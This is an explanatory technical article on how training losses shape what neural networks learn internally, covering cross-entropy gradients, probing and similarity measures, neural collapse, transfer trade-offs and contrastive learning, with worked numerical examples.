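# How Loss Functions Shape What Neural Networks Learn Internally

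## What a loss function does to the inside of a network

A loss function is a formula that scores how wrong a neural network's outputs are, and training adjusts the network to lower that score. The formula refers only to outputs, such as the probability the network gave to the right word. Yet trained networks contain a good deal of organised structure that is not part of the formula. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." For example, researchers who inspected early text-processing networks by hand found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

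### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a fixed curve, the activation function. Training adjusts the multipliers (weights) and the constants (biases). In symbols, a layer turns an input x into

h = σ(Vx + b),

with V for the table of weights, b for the biases and σ for the activation function. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; another is tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The numbers in h are the layer's activations, and together they form the network's representation of that input at that layer. Training data supply the inputs and the desired outputs. They leave the layers in between, the hidden layers, unspecified.

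For a network that predicts quantities, the classic loss is squared error,

L = ½ Σⱼ (ŷⱼ − yⱼ)²,

where ŷⱼ is the j-th output and yⱼ its target. Doubling an error quadruples its cost, so large misses dominate. Pareschi (2026), in *From Horner's rule to neural networks*, stresses that this is a modelling choice and no neutral default: a loss that summed absolute errors would respond differently to outliers.

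Gradient descent lowers the loss. The gradient gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and each training step moves every weight a little the opposite way:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w.

The step size η is the learning rate. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and it usually works from small random batches of examples.

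Backpropagation computes the gradients. It starts from the error at the output, which is ŷ − y for squared error, and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input. At each layer it multiplies the incoming error signal by the slope of the activation function, then by the layer's weights, and passes the result to the layer below. The gradient for a single weight is the error signal at the unit the weight feeds into times the activation of the unit it comes from. One backward pass computes the gradients for every weight in the network, and Pareschi compares the computation this takes to a small number of forward passes.

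*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that made backpropagation widely known, contains an early example of a network learning structure that nobody had specified. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a five-layer network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to switch on the output unit for the right relative. Each of the 24 people had their own input and output units, so the encoding contained no information about similarities between them. The people's input units fed a layer of only six hidden units. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one of the six separated English from Italian, another encoded the person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. Most of the six did not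 encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar representations. The network answered the four held-out facts correctly.

Four facts are a small test, and Rumelhart and colleagues inferred the units' roles by inspecting the weights. They also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the result easier to interpret, so squared error was not the only influence on the hidden layer. This shrinkage is a regulariser, which restricts the weights but does not measure performance on the task.

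### The cross-entropy gradient

Classification, and with it most language modelling, uses a different loss. The final layer multiplies the last hidden vector h by a table of output weights W, with one row per class, to give one raw score per class. These scores, z = Wh, are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and cross-entropy charges the network minus the log of the probability given to the correct class c:

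L = −log p_c.

The loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Language models are also classifiers. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes them as feature extractors for a very large classifier, whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next.

The gradient takes two lines. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

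L = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Differentiating the second term by zₖ gives exactly pₖ. Differentiating the first gives −1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Writing the target y as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere,

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ,

or predicted probability minus target. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) carries the derivation one step further back. Since z = Wh, the chain rule gives the hidden vector the gradient Wᵀ(p − y), a sum of the rows of W, each multiplied by that class's error. The gradient for row k of W is (pₖ − yₖ)h.

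Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so the hidden vector moves towards the output weights of the correct class and away from those of the wrong classes. The push away is strongest for the wrong classes to which the network gave the most probability. By the same rule, the correct class's output weights move towards the hidden vector and the wrong classes' weights move away from it. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) presents these updates as a pair of coupled equations, in which the features and the weights each set the direction of the other's movement.

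For example, a network with three classes maps a picture of a cat to the hidden vector h = (1, 1). Its output weights are (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (−1, −1) for car.

| Class | Logit | Probability p | Target y | p − y | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.488 | 1 | −0.512 | 0.806 |
| dog | 1 | 0.488 | 0 | 0.488 | 0.177 |
| car | −2 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

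The loss is −log 0.488, or 0.718. The gradient on the hidden vector is

−0.512 × (1, 0) + 0.488 × (0, 1) + 0.024 × (−1, −1) = (−0.536, 0.464).

With a learning rate of 0.5, h moves to (1.268, 0.768). This treats h as directly adjustable, as it is when the first layer stores one vector per input. In a deeper network, the same gradient passes back to the earlier layers and changes their weights. In the same step, the cat weights become (1.256, 0.256), the dog weights (−0.244, 0.756) and the car weights (−1.012, −1.012). The loss drops to 0.215. The picture's representation started halfway between cat and dog and now leans towards cat. The first hidden coordinate rose because the cat weights already lay along it, not because the formula assigned it to cats. Different starting weights would have moved h in a different direction.

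Only directions that W can express reach the hidden layer. Nothing is lost in this three-class example, because the entries of p − y always sum to zero and two hidden dimensions are enough to represent the error. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens but usually only a few thousand hidden dimensions. In five model families, Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the length of the logit gradient lies in directions that the output weights cannot pass back. They argue that this makes training much less efficient. As evidence, they compare two-billion-parameter models whose output layers they narrowed artificially. The widest version reached the narrowest one's final loss 16 times sooner.

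Narrowing the output layer limits both the directions of error sent backward and what the model can predict. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) separates the two effects. Halving only the range of directions sent backward raised the loss of a small language model by 0.059, while narrowing the output layer itself raised it by 0.180. The part of the error that never reaches the hidden layer still trains the output weights, and removing it from their updates hurt Murugan's smallest model more than any other intervention. The compression is therefore real, but the harm remains unproven. Murugan's larger model, with 2.26 million parameters, is too small to settle the question for large models.

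Developers apply this training process in stages. Pretraining uses a huge general dataset, typically with cross-entropy on the next token as the loss. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues on a smaller, chosen dataset, often with the same loss. Reinforcement learning replaces the target answer with a reward. The network produces an output, a grader scores it, and training makes highly scored outputs more probable. The term "objective" covers whatever training optimises, whether that is a loss to lower, a reward to raise or a sum of several terms.

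### Two meanings of "emergent"

Emergent structure is internal organisation or behaviour that training produces even though the objective does not specify it. The generation unit in the family-tree network is an example. Emergent structure, in this sense, need not appear suddenly.

Much writing on language models uses "emergent" differently, for an ability that larger models have, smaller models lack, and nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this the most used definition in the academic literature. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), object that sudden jumps in ability have little to do with emergence as other sciences understand it. A fluid has emergent properties because we can describe it with a few bulk quantities, such as pressure, instead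 of the positions of countless molecules. By analogy, they would reserve the word for cases where good performance comes with new, compressed representations inside the network. Their standard is stricter than the definition of emergent structure above, but applying either one requires examining the network's internals.

A network's internal structure can also develop gradually while its ability appears suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). The mechanism that solves unseen sums grew steadily during a long plateau in test accuracy, before accuracy rose sharply.

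### How researchers measure the insides

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's internal representation. Researchers freeze the network, record its activations on labelled inputs and fit the probe to predict the labels. High accuracy shows that the information is present in an easily read form, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the label, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, and a flexible enough probe may compute the answer itself. Researchers usually check for this with a control task, in which they fit the same probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. Low accuracy on the real labels does not show that the information is absent, because the network may hold it in a form that a linear model cannot read.

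Probes require a guess about what to look for. Similarity matrices do not. Stack the representations of n inputs as the rows of a matrix X, and subtract each column's mean. The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ then holds the dot product of every pair of inputs, a record of which ones the network places together and which it keeps apart. Rotating the whole arrangement leaves K unchanged, so it allows comparison between networks whose individual units do not correspond. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, compares two such matrices:

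CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √(tr(K₁K₁) · tr(K₂K₂)).

Here tr(K₁K₂) is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. A score of 1 means the two arrangements are the same up to rotation and overall scale.

Raw similarity scores are misleading. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that even unrelated representations get a positive score. This score grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, so wide networks tend to look alike. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers similarly inflates the scores of deep networks. They correct for this by shuffling the correspondence between the two networks' inputs many times and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs reach. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator, but that a closely related distance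 does. Scores can also be too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how irrelevant noise lowers the CKA of otherwise identical representations.

Another problem is that the biggest pattern in a representation may not be the most important one, and better statistics do not fix this. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy (a linear function) and one hard (a highly nonlinear one). The network reported both perfectly on new data, yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. Networks trained to report both features looked very similar to networks trained to report only the easy one, according to a similarity measure from the same family as CKA.

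To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene. One method erases it: given a probe direction w, replace h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which removes everything that this probe could read, and see whether behaviour changes. Another, activation patching, copies activations recorded on one input into the network's run on a different input. If the output shifts towards the first input's answer, the copied activations influence it. These tests have blind spots as well. Behaviour may survive an erasure because the network holds a second copy of the information, and Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention can change the output by disturbing some unrelated pathway.

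Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and patching on an image network that counts objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the image patches that contained objects. Yet copying one such patch's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their activations did not change the answer. These results come from one model on one artificial task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related gap. Deleting features on which both a probe and the model's output depended flipped the output substantially more than deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

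### What else decides the insides

These tools reveal different internal structures in networks trained with the same loss. The loss constrains a network's outputs, but a network can compute the same function in many ways, so the data, architecture and optimiser also help determine which way it learns to do so.

*Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) provides the cleanest comparison of architectures. In its experiment, networks with one hidden layer learned to sort four clusters of points into two classes. All the networks used cross-entropy loss, and only the activation function differed. Both kinds of network learned the classes. The tanh networks arranged their hidden layer by class and gradually lost other distinctions among the clusters. In the ReLU networks, groupings they had not been trained on became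 easier to decode during training. The difference arises in the backward pass. A ReLU unit has zero slope on inputs that leave it inactive, so only inputs that already activate it contribute to its gradient, and it specialises further in those. A tanh unit responds to inputs on both sides of zero and learns what the members of a class have in common.

Data matter because they often allow a network to reach the same low loss in several ways. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. Colour became almost perfectly decodable, while in some layers shape became less decodable than it had been before training. Colour had also been easier to decode from the untrained network, so the architecture contributes to the outcome too. The order of learning also matters. In the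 experiments that Lampinen and colleagues discuss, training the hard feature first reduced its disadvantage.

The optimiser can affect which solution a model learns, even when the model has no hidden layers. Pareschi points out that a model with more adjustable numbers than data points may have infinitely many exact fits, so something other than the loss has to determine which one is learned, such as a preference for small weights, an iterative method or a stopping rule. Suppose the only requirement is that two weights sum to 2. Gradient descent on squared error reaches (1, 1) from (0, 0) and (2.5, −0.5) from (3, 0), and the loss is zero at both endpoints.

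## Classification losses and the arrangement of classes

A classifier can label every training example correctly with almost any arrangement of the classes in its last hidden layer, as long as the output layer can separate them. Networks that keep training after they have labelled every example correctly tend towards one arrangement, in which all the training images of a class have nearly the same representation and the classes are equally far apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this state neural collapse after finding it across three network architectures and seven standard classification datasets.

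Collapse appears late, in what they call the terminal phase of training. This phase begins when the network first makes no errors on its training examples. The loss can still fall after that, as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers. As it falls, four things happen in the last hidden layer:

1. The representations of each class converge on their average, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as wide as possible. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The general name for this shape is a simplex.
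3. Each class's output weights line up with its class mean.
4. The network's decision comes down to picking the class whose mean is nearest.

The results above concern training data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained several architectures on five image datasets until the loss was close to zero, and compared the variance within classes to the variance between class means. This ratio usually fell close to zero on training images but never did on test images. With larger training sets, variation within classes at the end of training was lower on test images and higher on training images. Hui and colleagues conclude that collapse is an optimisation phenomenon with no clear link to how well a network handles new data. Consistent with this, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural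 Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, found that large networks collapse even when the labels are random.

### Why equal separation is optimal

The standard explanation sets aside every layer except the last. A large enough network can produce almost any representation for each training example, so the analysis treats those representations as free variables and asks which ones minimise the loss. Let there be K classes with n examples each, let hₖᵢ be the representation of example i in class k, and let wₖ be the output weights of class k. The quantity to minimise is

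(1/Kn) Σₖ Σᵢ L(hₖᵢ, k) + (λ_W/2) Σₖ ‖wₖ‖² + (λ_H/2) Σₖ Σᵢ ‖hₖᵢ‖²,

where L is cross-entropy and the other two terms are weight decay, a regulariser that charges for squared length. Without weight decay there would be no optimum at all, since scaling up the logits of a correct classifier always lowers its cross-entropy. Real training penalises the weights of every layer and not the representations themselves. Zhu and colleagues argue that the difference is harmless, because small weights acting on bounded inputs keep the representations small too.

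Within-class collapse follows from averaging. Replacing every representation in a class with the class mean cannot raise the average cross-entropy loss, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the representation. It also strictly reduces the average squared length, unless the representations were already identical. Spread within a class therefore increases the penalty on squared length without lowering the cross-entropy, so each class needs only one vector, hₖ.

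The next question is how the classes should sit relative to one another. Define the margin mₖ as the correct logit minus the average of the wrong ones. For a given margin, cross-entropy is lowest when all the wrong logits are equal, and it is then

L = log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−mₖ)).

This function is also convex, so for a given average margin the total loss is lowest when every class has the same margin. What remains is to make the average margin as large as possible without lengthening the vectors. Since the logits are dot products,

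mₖ = (K/(K − 1)) (wₖ − w̄)·hₖ,

where w̄ is the mean of the output weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for fixed total squared lengths the sum of these margins is largest when w̄ is zero and each hₖ is the same multiple of wₖ.

These conditions pin down the geometry. Representations align with output weights. Equal wrong logits mean that every pair of weight vectors has the same dot product, and equal margins then mean that all the vectors have the same length. Because the vectors sum to zero, taking the dot product of that sum with any one of them gives

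‖w‖² + (K − 1)‖w‖² cos θ = 0, so cos θ = −1/(K − 1).

In the symmetric arrangement of three classes, the cosine between any two weight vectors is −1/2, so they are 120 degrees apart. Let the weights be (1, 0) for cat, (−0.5, 0.866) for dog and (−0.5, −0.866) for car, and let each representation point the same way as its class's weights but be twice as long. A cat then gets logits of 2, −1 and −1, and the loss is log(1 + 2e⁻³), about 0.095. Placing vectors of the same lengths at right angles in three dimensions gives logits of 2, 0 and 0 and a loss of 0.240. A lopsided arrangement in the plane, with cat and dog 90 degrees apart and car 135 degrees from both, gives an average loss of 0.125. The loss for cars is lower than in the symmetric arrangement, but the losses for cats and dogs rise by more than it falls.

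As classes are added, the angle between any two class means shrinks towards 90 degrees. It is about 96 degrees for ten classes and 90.06 degrees for a thousand. At the optimum, the mean for cats is as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for cars, so the class means no longer reflect any similarities between classes that the network learned earlier in training.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, when there are more feature dimensions than classes, this problem has no bad local minima where training could get stuck, because the loss decreases in some direction from every stationary point other than the optimum. In their experiments, three quite different optimisers all trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to collapse. Since the final arrangement of the output weights is known in advance, they also tried fixing those weights as a simplex from the start and reducing the number of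 features to the number of classes. This reduced memory use by over 20% on ResNet-18 without hurting accuracy.

The derivation assumes that every class has the same number of examples and that the representations have at least K − 1 dimensions, which the simplex requires. Language models cannot meet the dimension requirement because they have far more tokens in their vocabularies than hidden dimensions. The derivation also assumes free representations, but this is less of a concern now that *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) has extended the optimality result to two architectures used in practice.

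### Other losses and other targets

Little of the argument is specific to cross-entropy. It relies on the loss being lowest, for a given margin, when the wrong logits are equal. Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) prove in *Are All Losses Created Equal* that any loss that has this property and meets a mild condition on its shape has the same simplex optimum, including two popular variants of cross-entropy.

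Label smoothing spreads a little of the target probability evenly across all classes. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the correct class has a target of 0.91 and each wrong class 0.01. Plain cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin between the correct class's logit and the others grows. Without weight decay, the smoothed loss is lowest when the margin over every wrong class is log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability given to the correct class, so easy examples count for less. At γ = 3, the loss on an example with p = 0.9 shrinks to a thousandth of its cross-entropy.

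For squared error, Zhou and colleagues rely on earlier proofs of collapse. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 800 passes through the data with each of the four losses. Every run reached 100% training accuracy, every measure of collapse fell to a small value, and test accuracy was largely the same across losses. Results differed between losses in narrower networks and shorter runs. They argue that one loss outperforms another only when training stops short of the optimum that all four share.

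For squared error, however, the optimum depends on the output layer's bias, as Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) show in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*. With no bias, the class means sit at right angles to one another. With a bias under little or no weight decay, they form a simplex, and stronger weight decay on the bias gives shapes in between. This follows from the labels. The usual targets for three classes are the one-hot vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are themselves at right angles. A free bias absorbs their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and leaves vectors such as (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which are at 120 degrees to one another. The optimal shapes differ only in where their centre lies, so subtracting the overall mean from the features turns each of them into a simplex.

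Massion and colleagues also changed the label vectors. Each class still shrinks to a point whatever label vectors are used, but rotating them all rotates the output weights with them and leaves the features where they were, so the weights no longer line up with the class means. The equal spacing of classes also seems to come from the labels. They conjecture that, for balanced classes, the features take the simplex shape, up to a shift, exactly when the label vectors do.

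The role of the targets is easier to see in regression, because numerical targets have a structure of their own. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, trained networks with squared error on tasks such as predicting speed and steering angle from driving simulator images. In the layers near the output, the features occupied only as many dimensions as the target had, and their similarity matrix closely matched that of the targets. Images with similar steering angles had similar features, and the features preserved the full range of targets rather than shrinking to points. Classification fits the same rule. Balanced one-hot labels are equally far apart for every pair of classes, so their covariance already has the simplex pattern seen in collapsed features.

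The networks' features even reflected redundancy in the targets. In one dataset, the targets are four measurements of how long the same matrix multiplication takes to run. The four numbers are so closely related that they amount to about one, and the features in the collapsed layers used about one dimension rather than four.

Weight decay was necessary for this. The driving networks trained with little or no weight decay still reached low training and test error, but their features varied in many directions unrelated to the target. The free-feature model explains this variation, because without a penalty the network can add components to its features that don't affect the output. Too much weight decay raised the error, and with extreme weight decay the optimum is a network whose last layer is all zeros. Rangamani and Unal present the collapse of deeper layers as an empirical finding. Theory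 for those layers is unsettled, since in the many-layer version of the free-feature model some solutions for three or more classes improve on full collapse by using even fewer dimensions.

### Class separation and transfer

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* that the choice of loss matters a great deal for transfer, the reuse of features on a new task, even if the common losses share an optimum. They trained eight ResNet-50 image networks with each of nine objectives on the thousand classes of ImageNet. Some objectives change the loss itself, while others add a regulariser near the output. To test linear transfer, they fitted linear probes to each network's last hidden layer on eight other datasets, including one of cars labelled by model. They also fully fine-tuned networks on the same datasets.

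The table gives the results for ImageNet and Cars. Class separation is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance overall, with distance measured by angle. It equals 1 when every class has shrunk to a point.

| Objective | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Cars, linear transfer (%) | Cars, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
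| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| Dropout on the last hidden layer | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 | 91.2 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 | 91.2 |
| Extra weight decay on the output layer | 77.7 | 0.572 | 50.3 | 91.5 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

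Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision. Cosine softmax computes logits from the angles between features and output weights, ignoring their lengths. Both score 0.9 points higher than plain softmax on ImageNet, but cosine softmax scores more than 23 points lower than plain softmax on Cars. Across the objectives, greater class separation was associated with worse linear transfer, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

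The nine objectives differ in many ways besides separation, so varying only the temperature of cosine softmax is a more informative test. The temperature divides the logits and so sets how sharp the output probabilities can be. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% and separation from 0.236 to 0.634, but reduced transfer accuracy on Cars from 62.9% to 38.6%. Raising it further to 0.08 increased separation to 0.770 and reduced Cars accuracy to 25.7%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6%.

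Networks trained with different objectives had similar representations, as measured by CKA, through the early and middle layers and differed consistently only in about the last third. Fine-tuning changes those late layers substantially, which would explain why the fine-tuned accuracies in the last column of the table are so close. Averaged over all eight datasets, they ranged only from 85.1% to 86.4%. The main exception was SUN397, a dataset of scenes, where cosine softmax reached 56.9%, compared with 63.4% for plain softmax.

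The conflict with Zhou and colleagues comes mostly from different experimental conditions. They trained networks on ten classes until the networks collapsed, compared accuracy on those same classes, and explicitly left transfer to later work. Kornblith and colleagues chose when to stop training by accuracy on held-out images, and class separations between 0.349 and 0.845 show that none of their networks had fully collapsed. Networks that would eventually reach the same collapsed state can still differ greatly before they reach it, and once fully collapsed they might all transfer equally badly. Longer training on ImageNet may not have removed the differences between Kornblith and colleagues' networks, because class separation under plain softmax peaked early and then fell.

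Hui and colleagues tested how transfer changes as a network trained with a single loss, cross-entropy, collapses. They trained it to sort images into two broad classes, such as animals and objects, and saved it at various stages. Then they fine-tuned each saved version to recognise the original, finer classes. The more collapsed versions did worse. If ten kinds of image collapsed completely to two points, with five kinds at each, no classifier using only those points could exceed 20% accuracy. Real networks stay above that limit because collapse is incomplete on new images.

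Here the damage persisted after fine-tuning, whereas Kornblith and colleagues saw little lasting damage. This may be because training on two broad labels encourages a network to keep much less detail than training on a thousand narrow ones, and because the digit-recognition version of the experiment had only 500 images for fine-tuning. The more collapsed networks had also trained for longer, so collapse may not be the only cause of the damage.

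Separation helps when the new task uses the training classes, because the features have specialised in those classes. When Kornblith and colleagues fitted a new output layer for the original ImageNet classes, using only 40,000 images, the well-separated features did best and those from plain softmax did worst. Features with slightly more separation also did slightly better on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are ImageNet classes.

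Recent work supports this narrower version of the trade-off. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-layer network after one gradient step on squared error. For two training classes, the step adds a component to the features that depends on β·x, where x is the input and β is roughly the difference between the two class averages. Two unseen classes on opposite sides of this direction move apart. Two on the same side become harder to separate, and the effect grows with their similarity to the training data. Inputs at right angles to β keep only their random initial features. A network trained to tell cats from cars should therefore separate lynxes from lorries but become worse at telling lynxes from tigers. In experiments on real images, adding related training classes improved the clustering of unseen classes, but adding unrelated ones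 did not. However, the analysis covers only one gradient step, well before collapse, and the paper does not compare losses.

*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that pretrained networks transfer better when their features are already close to collapse on the new dataset's classes. The paper relaxes this requirement for networks trained without labels, because variation within a class does little harm unless it lies along the directions that separate one class from another. A network can therefore form tight clusters along the directions a task needs and keep its other information. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) notes that strong class separation can also help a network recognise inputs unlike anything in its training data, although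 the same compression may remove the variety that new tasks require.

None of these three repeats the nine-way comparison on today's largest networks. Kornblith and colleagues expected that bigger datasets with richer labels might reduce the trade-off, partly because the training classes would already include more of the downstream classes.

### Cross-entropy as clustering

Collapsed classes look like the output of a clustering algorithm, and cross-entropy has a mathematical connection to clustering. Suppose a model has several cluster centres, and dⱼ is the distance of an input from centre j. The loss

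L = −log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

is low when the input is close to at least one centre. Its gradient is

∂L/∂dⱼ = exp(−dⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ) = rⱼ.

Statisticians call rⱼ the responsibility of cluster j, meaning the probability that the input belongs to it. For distances of 1, 2 and 4, the responsibilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. A gradient step pulls the nearest centre strongly towards the input and barely moves the farthest. Expectation-maximisation (EM), the classical algorithm for fitting clusters, alternates between computing these same responsibilities and moving each centre to the responsibility-weighted average of the data.

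*Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (Oursland, 2025; revised July 2026) applies this to classifiers by treating each logit as a negative distance, dⱼ = −zⱼ. Cross-entropy becomes d_c + log Σₖ exp(−dₖ), where c is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to dⱼ is yⱼ − rⱼ, which is the familiar predicted-minus-target rule with the sign reversed. The label now determines which cluster the input should belong to. If the input above belongs to the centre at distance 2, the three gradients are −0.705, 0.741 and −0.035, so descent reduces that distance and increases the other two.

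Oursland acknowledges that the identity is a special case of Fisher's identity from the EM literature, and that statisticians showed in the 1990s that gradient steps and EM steps weight the data in the same way but follow different paths. Oursland's contribution is to point out that ordinary training objectives already have this form. The term "implicit EM" does not imply a convergence guarantee.

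Calling the logits distances is an interpretation, since the algebra holds for any numbers at all. In one case it is exact. The squared distance between a representation and a weight vector is

‖h − wₖ‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖wₖ‖² − 2wₖ·h.

If all the weight vectors have the same length, the terms ‖h‖² and ‖wₖ‖² in the squared distance are the same for every class and cancel in the softmax, so the logit wₖ·h and minus half the squared distance give identical probabilities. Neural collapse makes the lengths equal. Before collapse they can differ, and the network can assign an input to a class with a long weight vector even when the input lies nearer to another class's weight vector.

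The identity also does not explain why classes contract. By itself, the unlabelled version of the loss permits a trivial solution in which every input maps to one point, a form of representation collapse. The responsibilities also exist only when the class probabilities must sum to a fixed total, as they do in a softmax. Sigmoid cross-entropy and squared error have no such constraint, yet in the networks of Kornblith and colleagues both produced tighter classes than softmax did, squared error by a wide margin. The averaging argument also covers those losses, because it needs only a convex loss and a penalty on length.

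## Losses that compare embeddings, and how they avoid collapse

In a classifier, the labels keep different classes apart, but many image networks now train without labels, on a loss that compares embeddings with one another. The usual method makes two altered copies of a photograph, such as two random crops, and trains the network to give both the same embedding. Researchers call the copies views, and two views of one photograph a positive pair. A crop of a dog's head and a crop of its back share few pixels, so a network that matches them has to detect something they have in common, such as the kind of animal. Developers then use the embeddings for labeled tasks, often by fitting a linear probe to the frozen network.

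The simplest loss of this kind is the average squared distance between the embeddings of a positive pair,

L = E ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²,

where f(x) and f(y) are the embeddings of the two views and E is an average over the data. This loss has a perfect solution that is useless. A network that outputs (0.3, 0.7) for every photograph has a loss of exactly zero. The gradient is zero too, so gradient descent never leaves this solution. This is complete representation collapse. In a partial version, dimensional collapse, the embeddings differ but use only a few of the available dimensions, and the matching loss does not penalise that either. Neural collapse is a different state, because there the labels hold the class means apart.

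A network can also match views through shortcuts subtler than a constant output. In *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA*, Kulczykowski and Łabędzki (2026) trained a network to match fragments of a molecule to nearly complete versions of it. They supplied 217 chemical measurements of the whole molecule, but only with the nearly complete views. If every view had included the measurements, the network could have matched views by those numbers alone and ignored the molecule's structure.

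### Pushing different images apart

Contrastive learning prevents collapse with negatives, which are views of other, randomly chosen images. For a positive pair x and y and M negatives xᵢ⁻, the contrastive loss is

L = −log [ exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) / (exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(xᵢ⁻)·f(y)/τ)) ].

Here τ is the temperature, and all embeddings have length 1, since otherwise the network could lower the loss just by making them longer. The formula is the cross-entropy for identifying which of M + 1 candidates comes from the same image as y, so the predicted-minus-target rule applies. Each step moves f(y) towards its partner and away from the negatives, most strongly from those it already resembles. A constant output now does no better than guessing, which with 256 negatives gives a loss of log 257, or about 5.55.

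Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that this loss splits into two parts as the number of negatives grows. After subtracting log M, it converges to

−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(y)] + Eₓ log E_{x⁻} exp(f(x⁻)·f(x)/τ).

The first part is lowest under perfect alignment, when the two views of every image have identical embeddings. The second is lowest under perfect uniformity, when the embeddings spread evenly over the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length 1. The optimum therefore determines how all the embeddings are distributed, even though the formula contains only dot products between pairs. For a constant output, the parts are −1/τ and 1/τ, which sum to 0. For two-dimensional embeddings and τ = 0.5, perfect alignment and uniformity would give a lower loss, −2 + 0.82 = −1.18.

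Wang and Isola also wrote the two properties as separate losses. Alignment is the average distance between positive pairs, raised to a chosen power. Uniformity is

log E exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²),

where x and y are now independent images and t is a positive constant. A simpler measure, such as the average dot product, would not enforce an even spread. If half the images sit at one point of a circle and half at the opposite point, the average dot product is zero, the same as for an even spread. With t = 2, the uniformity loss separates the two cases: it is −0.69 for the two points and −1.58 for the even spread.

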